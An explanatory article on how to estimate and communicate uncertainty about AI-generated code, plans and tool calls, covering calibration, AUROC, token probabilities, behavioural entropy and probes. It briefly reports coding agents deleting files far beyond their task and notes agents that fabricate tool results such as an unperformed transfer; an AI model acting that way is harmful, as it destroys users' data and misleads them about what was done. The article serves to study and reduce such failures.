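# Communicating uncertainty about AI-generated code, plans and tool calls

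## What it means to be unsure about an action

When a language model writes a program, lays out a plan or operates other software, its output is an action, meaning that it will change something once it runs. Research on uncertainty about actions examines how likely an action is to do what the user intended, how a system can estimate that likelihood, and how it can communicate the estimate so that the user can use it well. The measures come largely from weather forecasting and predate language models, but researchers have only recently applied them to actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 papers on uncertainty in language models, and almost none of those from before 2024 are about agents.

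An agent here is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it stops. Many of its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, for example a function that executes a shell command or books a flight.

### Four doubts about one request

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old log files" on a server. (Log files record a program's activity.) The agent writes a command that removes every file in the log folder unchanged for thirty days. Someone deciding whether to let the command run can doubt four separate things.

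The command may not run at all. The agent may lack permission to delete in that folder, or the folder may have a different name on this machine. This is usually the least harmful failure, because the command returns an error and the files are still there.

An action may run without doing what the user asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 27 of them, the model understood the task but used the tool wrongly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which Unix shells read as the user's home directory. The agent did not escape the character, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

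An action may do what the user asked but not what the user meant. The word "old" in a request, for example, could mean older than a month, older than the last release, or belonging to a service that the company has retired. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls this distance between meaning and program behaviour the intent gap, and gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would return 1, 2, 3, 4 and another would return 1, 3, 4, dropping every copy of the repeated number. Each program correctly implements one reading of the request, and inspecting the code won't reveal which reading the user intended.

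Finally, an action may do everything the user meant and also change something else. According to Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), a developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted some 48,000 working files in under two minutes. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent's job included clearing out a test copy of the developer's files, but the copy contained 614 Windows folders that pointed to the originals. The agent followed these pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. This is the developer's own account, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary, and a log folder can contain such pointers too.

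Measurements suggest treating uncertainty about an action's side effects separately from uncertainty about whether the action worked. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, more or less combines the two, dividing an agent's uncertainty among its reading of the instructions, its planning and the outcomes of its actions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine jobs and recorded both whether they met the objective and what else they changed. On file-management jobs, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the objective in 2% of runs and deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete in 12%. When the job was only to run or test a function, it missed the objective in 0.5% of runs and left unrequested files behind in 79%. The figures for objectives are less reliable, because a language model judged them and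 agreed with human annotators only 72% of the time, whereas the deletions come from comparing the files before and after. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, so the gap between the two kinds of failure matters more here than the rates.

Not every leftover file deserves a warning. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harm done by coding agents, sets out conditions for calling an outcome unintended: the user did not explicitly request it, a careful agent could have finished the task without it, it violates a normal expectation of context or safety, and it arose because the agent overgeneralised, misread the instruction or overstepped its authority. Trivial outcomes do not count. For example, the user may have wanted the agent to delete temporary files that a program generated, but deleting unrelated files in the same temporary folder is excessive. Applying these conditions takes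 judgement, so any estimate of the chance of side effects depends on that judgement too.

### How this differs from doubt about a fact

A question such as "What is the capital of France?" has one answer. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so a checker, or a method that samples several replies and looks for agreement, only has to compare meanings. This does not work for actions, because different text can have the same effect and the same text can have different effects. Lin and colleagues point out that two differently worded database queries may return the same rows. Two identical calls may also have different results if the environment changed in between. Five sampled programs may all be right even if they look nothing alike, while a command sampled five times in a row may still be wrong for the machine it runs on. Spiess, Gros and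 colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, therefore call an exact match with a reference solution an overly strict standard for code and prefer to run tests.

Because an action's effect depends on the environment, some of the uncertainty is not about the model. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) formally divides the state of the environment into the log of the interaction so far, which the agent can read in full, and the state of the underlying system, which it can observe only partially, through tool calls. The 614 pointers were part of the underlying system's state, so a model could be entirely certain of its own reasoning and still have no information about them.

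Incomplete requests are a source of doubt for questions as well as actions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has no single answer until one knows the country. They express a model's output as an average over the tasks that the user might have in mind, each weighted by its probability. The same averaging applies to success:

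$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sum_t \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{the user means } t)\,\Pr(\text{the user means } t)$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user takes "old" to mean older than thirty days. If so, the agent's command works 95% of the time; otherwise it never works. The chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. A flawless programmer could raise it only to 70%. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that more training cannot remove this uncertainty for a model, because it comes from information that the user has not given. A reply to the film question can at least list several countries and dates, whereas a deletion has to follow one reading.

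Some actions also can't be undone. Opening the wrong file wastes only a moment, but an email can't be taken back once the wrong person has read it. This difference affects when a system should ask first. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected in which the outcome of recovery was known, 40% described harm that was wholly or partly permanent, and another 29% described harm that took substantial effort to repair. People post about disasters more readily than about near misses, so these figures probably overstate the danger of a typical mistake.

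Uncertainty about actions is in one respect easier to handle than uncertainty about facts, because a developer can often run code on a copy of the system and see what happens before anyone relies on it. This advantage is smaller than it looks because tests are limited in what they can establish.

### What counts as success

To attach a probability to an action, one needs a success criterion: the test by which the action counts as having done what the user intended. For a single command the criterion might apply to that command alone. For an agent it usually applies to the trajectory, the full sequence of steps on one task. Lin and colleagues write it as

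$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is what the agent observed afterwards. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the trajectory met the criterion and 0 if it did not. The base rate is the share of successes among all the cases under study.

For code, the usual criterion is a set of tests. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, takes real problems from public software projects and asks for a patch, meaning a set of changes to the existing code. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the projects' developers wrote. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes those tests as necessary but insufficient, since some never run the code that the patch changed, and it adds stronger ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed,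 about one in five. Stricter tests can also reject valid patches. Before that evaluation, the researchers checked all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests depended on particular behaviour of the developers' own patch, so a different but valid solution might fail. They revised or removed those tests. Even a well-made test can show only that a patch is wrong, not that it is right, as *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out.

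The same applies to any probability of success. "An 80% chance that this patch works" may mean an 80% chance that it passes the available tests, which can be much higher than the chance that it does what the user meant.

### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate of success can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Spiess and colleagues use the standard illustration: if it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain, and likewise at every other level, the forecaster is well calibrated. With $c$ for the stated confidence, the condition is

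$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that occurs}$$

Confidence estimates discriminate if they rank actions that succeed above actions that fail, regardless of the absolute numbers. A reviewer with limited time depends mainly on discrimination.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from calibration. One sorts the $N$ actions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. If group $b$ has $n_b$ members, average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and success rate $\bar{y}_b$, then

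$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half.

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

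Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score responds to both properties at once. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. An agent has written 100 patches, of which 40 work, and three assessors state how likely each patch is to work.

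| Assessor | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for every patch | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 40% for every patch | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 70% for 50 patches (35 work), 10% for the other 50 (5 work) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Assessor A is overconfident by 40 points, and researchers also find overconfidence in agents. A's Brier score is 0.40, the average of 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the 40 working patches and 0.8² = 0.64 for each of the 60 faulty ones.

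Assessor B has learned only the base rate. It gives every patch a 40% chance of working, and 40% of them work, so its calibration is perfect. But identical scores don't help a reviewer who has time to read only half the patches, because any 50 the reviewer picks will contain about 30 of the 60 faulty ones. Spiess and colleagues warn about this case, in which an estimator has a near-zero ECE but no skill. B's Brier score is $p(1-p)$ for a base rate $p$, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and they use that value as a reference point. The skill score is the fraction by which an assessor improves on it. It is zero for B, negative for A and (0.24 − 0.15) / 0.24, or about 0.38, for C. C's score would be extraordinary in practice, since they note that Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

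Assessor C is as well calibrated as B, and it also tends to score working patches higher than faulty ones. Of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible pairs of a working and a faulty patch, the working patch scores higher in 1,575, the two tie in 750, and the faulty patch scores higher in 75. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81. A reviewer who reads the 50 patches that C marked at 10% will see 45 of the 60 faulty ones. For comparison, when Oh and colleagues tried three common estimators on simulated customer-service tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

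Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration either. If C added 20 points to every estimate, the order of the patches would not change, so the AUROC would stay at 0.81. But the ECE would rise to 0.20 and the Brier score to 0.19, and a team that merges everything above 85% without review would merge 15 faulty patches. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the AUROC's insensitivity to such shifts as a reason not to rely on it alone.

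Another weakness of the ECE is that it depends on how the patches are grouped. If C swapped its two labels, giving 10% to the better half and 70% to the worse, the ECE would be 0.60 with two groups. With all 100 patches in one group, the average confidence and the success rate would both be 40%, so the ECE would be zero. Calibration also depends on the criterion for success. If stronger tests rejected one in five of the 40 working patches, roughly the proportion in the SWE-bench study, 32 would remain, and B's perfectly calibrated 40% would become 8 points too high even though B hadn't changed.

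Even C's estimates are useful only if they inform the decision whether to run the patch, ask the user or stop. If the user is involved in that decision, the interface has to show the uncertainty in a form that a busy person will notice and understand. The user then has to respond by editing the patch, redirecting the agent, rejecting the work or taking over. A reviewer who accepts all 100 patches whatever the estimates are will get the same 60 faulty ones from C as from A.

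## Estimating whether generated code is correct

An assessor like C needs evidence from which to compute its percentages. A language model writes a program one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and computes a probability for each token. Using these probabilities as evidence takes the least extra computation, because the model already produces them while writing the code. Other estimators ask the model a second question, compare several programs written for the same request, run tests, or read the model's internal state. Some of these need access that users of commercial models don't have.

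### Generation probability

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the probabilities of a program's $n$ tokens. The two simplest summaries are the average and the product:

$$c_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \qquad\qquad c_{\text{tot}} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly this program, and it shrinks as the program gets longer. If a program has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.13. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens) or the lowest token probability.

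All of these measure how likely the text is, which doesn't establish whether the code works. Suppose the algorithm is fixed, but the model could give the loop variable any of ten names, each with a probability of 10%. Whichever name it writes, the product falls tenfold, even though the choice of name doesn't affect whether the program is correct.

A high average token probability may only mean that the code follows a familiar pattern. Spiess and colleagues show a line that GPT-3.5 wrote for a function that clears jobs from a list. The line has a known bug, but its tokens had an average probability of 91%. When they tested thousands of completed lines, only 52% of those with an average above 90% passed. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues describe a task to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. CodeLlama 7B gave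 a higher probability to an incorrect program, which looped over the odd positions, than to a correct one.

### Early measurements and Platt scaling

The 2024 study by Spiess and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because its models (GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2) are long out of date, but later work still uses its methods. The models' tasks were to fill in a missing line in each of 1,988 functions from real Python projects, write about a thousand short functions from descriptions, and repair about 3,100 one-line bugs.

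Where they could, the researchers measured success both by whether the generated code exactly matched the original and by whether it passed the project's tests. GPT-3.5's completed lines passed the tests 33% of the time and matched exactly 24% of the time. About half of the passing lines were not exact matches. About 7% of the exact matches failed the tests, because some tests were "flaky", meaning their results depended on things like the network or the order of execution.

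Generation probability was badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.73 depending on the model and task. For GPT-3.5, the average token probability was about 46 points too high on line completion. But the product of the token probabilities was far too low on function writing. On one benchmark, 72% of programs passed and the ECE was 0.71, so the product must have been close to zero for almost every program.

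A regular error of this kind is easy to correct. Platt scaling converts a raw confidence $c$ to log-odds $z$ and passes the result through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}} \qquad \text{where } z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Platt scaling fits $a$ and $b$ to past cases with known outcomes. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, a raw confidence of 90% becomes 52% and a raw 60% becomes 31%. The ranking of the programs stays the same as long as $a$ is positive, so Platt scaling can improve calibration but not discrimination.

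In the 2024 study, scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but part of that improvement was illusory. If the raw confidence has no relation to success, the best fit is $a = 0$, which turns any estimator into assessor B. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". After scaling, generation probability had a skill score of 0.07 to 0.09 on line completion and at best 0.15 on function writing. No estimator scored above 0.05 on repair.

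The fitted parameters also did not transfer well. When parameters fitted to line completion were applied to function writing, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A team that wants calibrated numbers therefore needs test results from its own kind of work, and in this study scaling could require more than 64 results before it helped at all.

### Asking the model

A developer can give the model the request and the finished code in a second prompt and ask how likely the code is to be correct. The model's answer, either a number or a phrase such as "almost certain", is its verbalised confidence. Alternatively, the developer can ask the model to answer true or false, and use the probability it assigns to the token "True" as the estimate.

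Both versions had a skill score of zero for GPT-3.5 on line completion, even after Platt scaling. Spiess and colleagues then added five earlier completions to the prompt, each marked as correct or incorrect. Randomly chosen examples made no difference after scaling. But when a text search picked the five examples most similar to the case being judged, the skill score rose to 0.08, and to 0.15 after scaling, the study's best result for line completion. The researchers suggest that a coding tool could collect such examples by logging its completions and their test results.

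*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL (the standard language for database queries), using five closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5). Verbalised confidence was erratic, with an AUROC on the Python problems of 0.80 for one Gemini model and 0.60, not far above guessing, for another. The probability of "True" was steadier on the same problems, at 0.75 to 0.83.

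They also measured how evenly the model's probability was spread over the leading candidate tokens at each position, and scored the program by its least certain position. This score usually distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones better than an average over all positions did, probably because a single wrong comparison operator can break forty lines of code but barely changes the average.

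### Comparing the behaviour of several programs

If a model writes ten programs for the same request and they all behave alike, its solution is at least stable. The corresponding method for factual questions groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how scattered the answers are. A language-inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, usually does the grouping. Bouchard and colleagues found that when it was applied to code, it put nearly all programs into one group regardless of what they did. For four of the five models, the resulting AUROC on Python was between 0.50 and 0.53.

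For code, one can group by behaviour instead. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent on every input, and settles for identical outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) does the same and also records crashes by type of error. If a share $P_i$ of the programs falls into group $i$, the entropy is

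$$H = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$$

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list. Six turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and the other four turn it into 1, 3, 4. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if no two did. Bouchard and colleagues turn entropy into a confidence by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.71 here. The disagreement here comes from the request, so the method can pick up ambiguity as well as programming errors.

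The entropy depends on which inputs are tested. On the list 1, 2, 3, which has no duplicates, all ten programs would return the same thing, so the entropy would be zero. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, group programs by symbolic execution, which replaces concrete inputs with symbols and so covers many inputs at once. Their system returns no answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold. Entropy also doesn't measure how much the groups differ, so a disagreement over one rare input counts as much as a disagreement over every input. The semantic-distance method also measures the distance between groups.

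*Functional Entropy* compares programs without running them, using a language model to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs on all valid inputs. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Estimator | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Certainty at the least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
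| Verbalised confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Entropy of behavioural groups (11 programs) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

Grouping by behaviour, in this version or one of two close variants, ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The entropy score was fairly well calibrated on Python without any scaling, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.15. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking of the methods probably matters more than the exact figures.

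No method did well on Java. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that Java's rigid boilerplate keeps the samples from varying enough. Many of the failures may also have little to do with the models. The five models ranged from 51% to 91% correct on Python, but all scored between 48% and 57% on Java. If vague problem statements or bad tests caused many of the Java failures, the models' own uncertainty could hardly have predicted them.

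A more basic limit of agreement is that a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. The ensemble method samples from several models, which helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. The extra sampling is a smaller problem, since five extra programs gave nearly the same AUROC as ten in most settings. The judge model also makes mistakes, mostly on the cautious side. It wrongly separated 10% to 18% of the Python programs from others that behaved the same.

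### Running generated tests

Running the program is more direct. If no tests exist, a model can write some, and the share that the program passes becomes the estimate. How much a pass is worth follows from Bayes' rule. Let $q$ be the chance that the program was correct before testing, $g$ the chance that a correct program passes and $f$ the chance that a faulty one passes. Then

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{q\,g}{q\,g + (1-q)\,f}$$

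Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct and correct programs always pass the tests. If one in ten faulty programs also passes, a program that passes has an 87% chance of being correct. If half of them pass, the chance is only 57%. A program that fails may still be correct, because flaky or mistaken tests sometimes reject good code. If correct programs pass 90% of the time and faulty ones 50% of the time, a program that fails has a 12% chance of being correct.

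Generated tests tend to have a high $f$ because they may not cover the inputs on which the program fails and, as Bouchard and colleagues point out, they may follow the same patterns as the model's own solutions. A model that takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number will probably write a test that expects 1, 2, 3, 4, so its program passes even though the user wanted 1, 3, 4. Tests written by people can also miss inputs on which a program fails, as shown by the one in five SWE-bench patches that failed under stronger tests.

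Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the code to using their own method when good tests and a reliable place to run them are available. For code that is hard to run, for example because it needs a private database, they recommend having a judge model group code by behaviour.

Functional tests also reveal little about security. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports that most earlier work compared confidence with functional correctness or general tasks and left out code security. A model's 90% confidence can therefore be well calibrated for functional correctness regardless of how often its code contains vulnerabilities.

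### Reading the model's internal state

While a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers, in this case whether a program will pass its tests. One of the simplest probes takes the average hidden state of correct programs, $\bar{h}_{+}$, and that of incorrect ones, $\bar{h}_{-}$, and scores a new program $x$ by how far its hidden state $h(x)$ lies along the line between them:

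$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-} \qquad\qquad s(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In 2025 Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues used a similar construction to choose among candidate programs, and it beat both generation probability and verbalised confidence. In the follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested how far the result depended on the set-up by trying 576 combinations of design choices, training data, benchmarks and models. The four models were open and had seven to eight billion parameters. The probe had to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

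On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use external software libraries, the best design was right 71% to 77% of the time. The average over all designs was 52% when the training examples came from the same benchmark, 35% when they came from another benchmark, and 22%, no better than guessing, when they were artificial.

The researchers suspected that the probes were learning irrelevant differences, such as variable names, so they built pairs of programs that differed only by a single deliberate bug. A probe trained on these BigCodeBench pairs distinguished the correct program from the buggy one in 83% of new pairs. But when it had to choose among four independently written programs, it was right only 20% of the time. Users need a probe that can judge unfamiliar programs, which is evidently a different task from spotting a damaged copy of a correct one.

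A model's hidden state can help predict whether its code will be correct before it writes any. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using 444 programming problems and one small model, Qwen3-4B. The model solved 40% of the problems at the first attempt, and the probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.88. Part of this came from prompt length, which alone gave 0.66, but the probe still reached 0.84 with the linear effect of length removed.

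This probe most likely detects how hard a problem is for the model. It gives the same score to every program the model might write for a prompt, so it can help decide whether to attempt a problem but not which of two drafts to keep. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 in the best setting on problems from the same source, LiveCodeBench. More elaborate probes that used many tokens were not consistently better than probes that used one. The probes were less accurate on other kinds of task, so their usefulness in real software projects is doubtful for now.

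Probes can also replace the sampling of many programs. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) describes probes that predict, from a single hidden state, whether the entropy of the behavioural groups would be high or low. These probes need sampled programs only for training. Because they learn to predict entropy, they presumably also miss the mistakes that a model makes every time.

*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) also cautions that a probe's high score may partly reflect what the probe learned from its training data rather than information the model already held. This matters for claims about what models "know", but a developer who only wants a warning that code may be wrong has more reason to worry about the failures on new data.

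### Estimates for single lines

A reviewer cannot tell from a score for a whole program which lines to check. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) estimated the correctness of individual lines. Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o write Python functions for 1,775 problems, and it solved 46% of them. For each failed program, they asked stronger models for the smallest repair that passed the tests, and treated the lines changed by that repair as wrong. This left 1,368 programs with labelled lines.

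They then compared several estimators. Token probability scored a line by its least likely token. For resampling, GPT-4o wrote five more versions of the program, and a line's confidence was the average share of versions that kept each of its tokens. For verbalised confidence, GPT-4o gave a number for each line. The probes used the hidden states of a much smaller open model as it read the finished code, because OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's hidden states.

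The last column of the table covers only RepoCod, a set of tasks from popular GitHub projects. For that column, the probes were trained only on the other three benchmarks. All skill scores were calculated after Platt scaling.

| Estimator for a line | AUROC, all problems | Skill score, all problems | Skill score, real projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
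| Resampling (five versions) | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe, 0.5-billion-parameter reader | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe, 7-billion-parameter reader | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The probes did best overall, and it is encouraging that a model with half a billion parameters can find errors in code from a much larger one. On real projects, though, resampling did clearly better. This is a little surprising, because resampling compares text, so it counts a renamed variable as a disagreement. Gros and Devanbu suggest that it works well there because the models trained on GitHub code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, which might do better with some training examples from real projects.

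Klassert also found single lines much harder to judge than whole programs. But when the program was known to be wrong, the three lines ranked most suspicious included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting. This suggests first using tests or a whole-program score to find the programs that probably fail, then ranking lines only within those.

### What users of closed models can compute

Probing a model's own hidden states requires its weights, so only the developer can do it unless the model is open. Generation probability and the probability of "True" require only token probabilities, which some closed models return, including the five in *Functional Entropy*, but others don't. As a substitute, Gros and Devanbu tried a small open model that takes the finished code as input. This works with any generator but requires labelled examples and a machine to run the small model.

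If a provider returns only text, its users can still ask for a stated confidence, sample several programs or run tests. Asking takes the fewest resources, but the stated confidence barely predicted whether code was correct on the real projects. Sampling multiplies the compute needed for generation, although the extra programs can be written in parallel. Running tests requires an environment where faulty code can't do harm.

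## Estimating whether a single tool call is right

A tool call is much shorter than a program, but a developer often can't try it out first. A money transfer, for example, takes effect the first time it runs. Estimates of whether a call is right therefore rely mostly on the model's token probabilities, the agreement among sampled calls and the model's hidden states.

### The parts of a call

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to "send Anna the 50 euros I owe her". The agent's call consists of a function name (transfer), argument names (recipient and amount) and a value for each argument (Anna Berg and 50).

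*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of error in tool calls. The model may name a function that doesn't exist, choose one that doesn't suit the request, give an argument an invalid value, leave out a required argument, or skip the tool and make up its result. An agent that skips the tool might, for example, report a transfer that never took place.

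Ordinary software can catch some of these errors before anything runs by checking the call against the function's description of its arguments and their types. A transfer without an amount fails this check. But if the user has two contacts named Anna, a transfer to the wrong one passes. Estimators are mainly useful for calls like this, which are well formed but wrong.

### Greedy negative log-likelihood

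A model decodes greedily if it always writes the most likely next token. The greedy negative log-likelihood (G-NLL) of the resulting call adds up the negative logarithms of its token probabilities:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p_j$$

G-NLL is the negative logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, so it ranks calls the same way the product does, with a higher G-NLL meaning more uncertainty. In the transfer example, we can assume for simplicity that each uncertain part is a single token and that the model assigns probability 1 to every other token.

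| Part of the call | Probability | Contribution to G-NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Function name | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Recipient | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Amount | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole call | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Nearly all the doubt concerns the recipient, so that is what the agent should ask about if it asks anything.

The product of token probabilities was a poor guide to whether a program was correct, partly because it shrinks as the program gets longer and when the model makes harmless choices, such as variable names. A tool call has less room for extra length or such choices because the function's description fixes most of the text. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) found an average token probability of 0.97 in tool calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to factual questions.

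### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups sampled calls by meaning and applies the entropy formula used for groups of programs, $-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$. In the discrete version, $P_i$ is again group $i$'s share of the samples. The other version computes $P_i$ by adding up the model's probabilities for the samples in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1.

Suppose the banking agent samples ten calls, of which six pay Anna Berg and four pay Anna Bauer. The discrete entropy is about 0.67, as it was for the ten programs that split six to four. Suppose also that three of the six calls to Anna Berg give the amount before the recipient. The order makes no difference to the bank, because each value is labelled with its argument's name. But a method that compares the calls as strings will form groups of 3, 3 and 4, which raises the entropy to about 1.09.

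Comparing syntax trees avoids this. A parser turns each call into a structure that records the function and the value of each named argument, regardless of the arguments' order or the spacing. The six calls to Anna Berg then have the same structure, and the entropy is 0.67 again. A language-inference model is unsuitable for grouping calls, as it was for programs. When Ye and colleagues tried this method on one model, the AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.75 when they compared strings.

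### How well the estimators rank calls

Ye and colleagues tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark with function descriptions and a reference call for each request. Some requests offer one function and others several, and some need more than one call. The researchers pooled all 1,000 requests because a real system would probably use the same cut-off for every kind. They counted a call as correct if its syntax tree matched the reference. They left out the roughly 3% of outputs that didn't parse, because those can't run and so can't do harm.

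Each model wrote one greedy call and ten samples per request. The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight models. For the last column, the researchers added requests that the available function could not fulfil.

| Estimator | All tasks combined | With unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| G-NLL, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy, comparing strings | 0.72 | 0.74 |
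| Semantic entropy, comparing syntax trees | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Least certain token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The ten extra samples did not improve the estimates for tool calls, whereas for programs, grouping samples by behaviour usually ranked first. The differences are small, though. Across the eight models, G-NLL's lead over the syntax-tree version was statistically significant only when unanswerable requests were included. On answerable requests, drawing 30 samples or sampling more randomly eliminated the difference.

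Sampling probably helps less because the model is nearly certain of most tokens, so it tends to write the same call again. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to look up the price of a sculpture and added the argument "year=1882", which the function doesn't accept. All the samples repeated the mistake, so they showed no disagreement. But the token "year" had a noticeably lower probability than its neighbours, which raised the G-NLL.

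Some of the remaining doubt is irrelevant, for example whether to use single or double quotation marks. Ye and colleagues therefore tried counting only the tokens that determine whether to make a call, how many calls to make, which function and arguments to use, and what values to give. The gain in AUROC was not statistically significant, but calibration improved, with a smoothed version of the ECE falling from 0.147 to 0.091. This makes sense because the product of all token probabilities was mostly too low, and leaving tokens out can only raise it.

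The product can also be too high. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama models on calls to 50 functions. The product was overconfident often enough that acting on it would have done more harm than good when mistakes had serious consequences. Its smoothed ECE was 0.18 to 0.31, even with formatting tokens left out. A team should therefore check whether the product is too high or too low on its own calls before correcting it.

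### What withholding uncertain calls achieves

An AUROC of 0.78 is hard to interpret, so Ye and colleagues also tested withholding the least certain 30% of calls, those with the highest G-NLL over meaningful tokens. Accuracy among the remaining calls rose from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest tasks, and from 79% to 86% on the hardest, where the model had to choose among several functions and make several calls.

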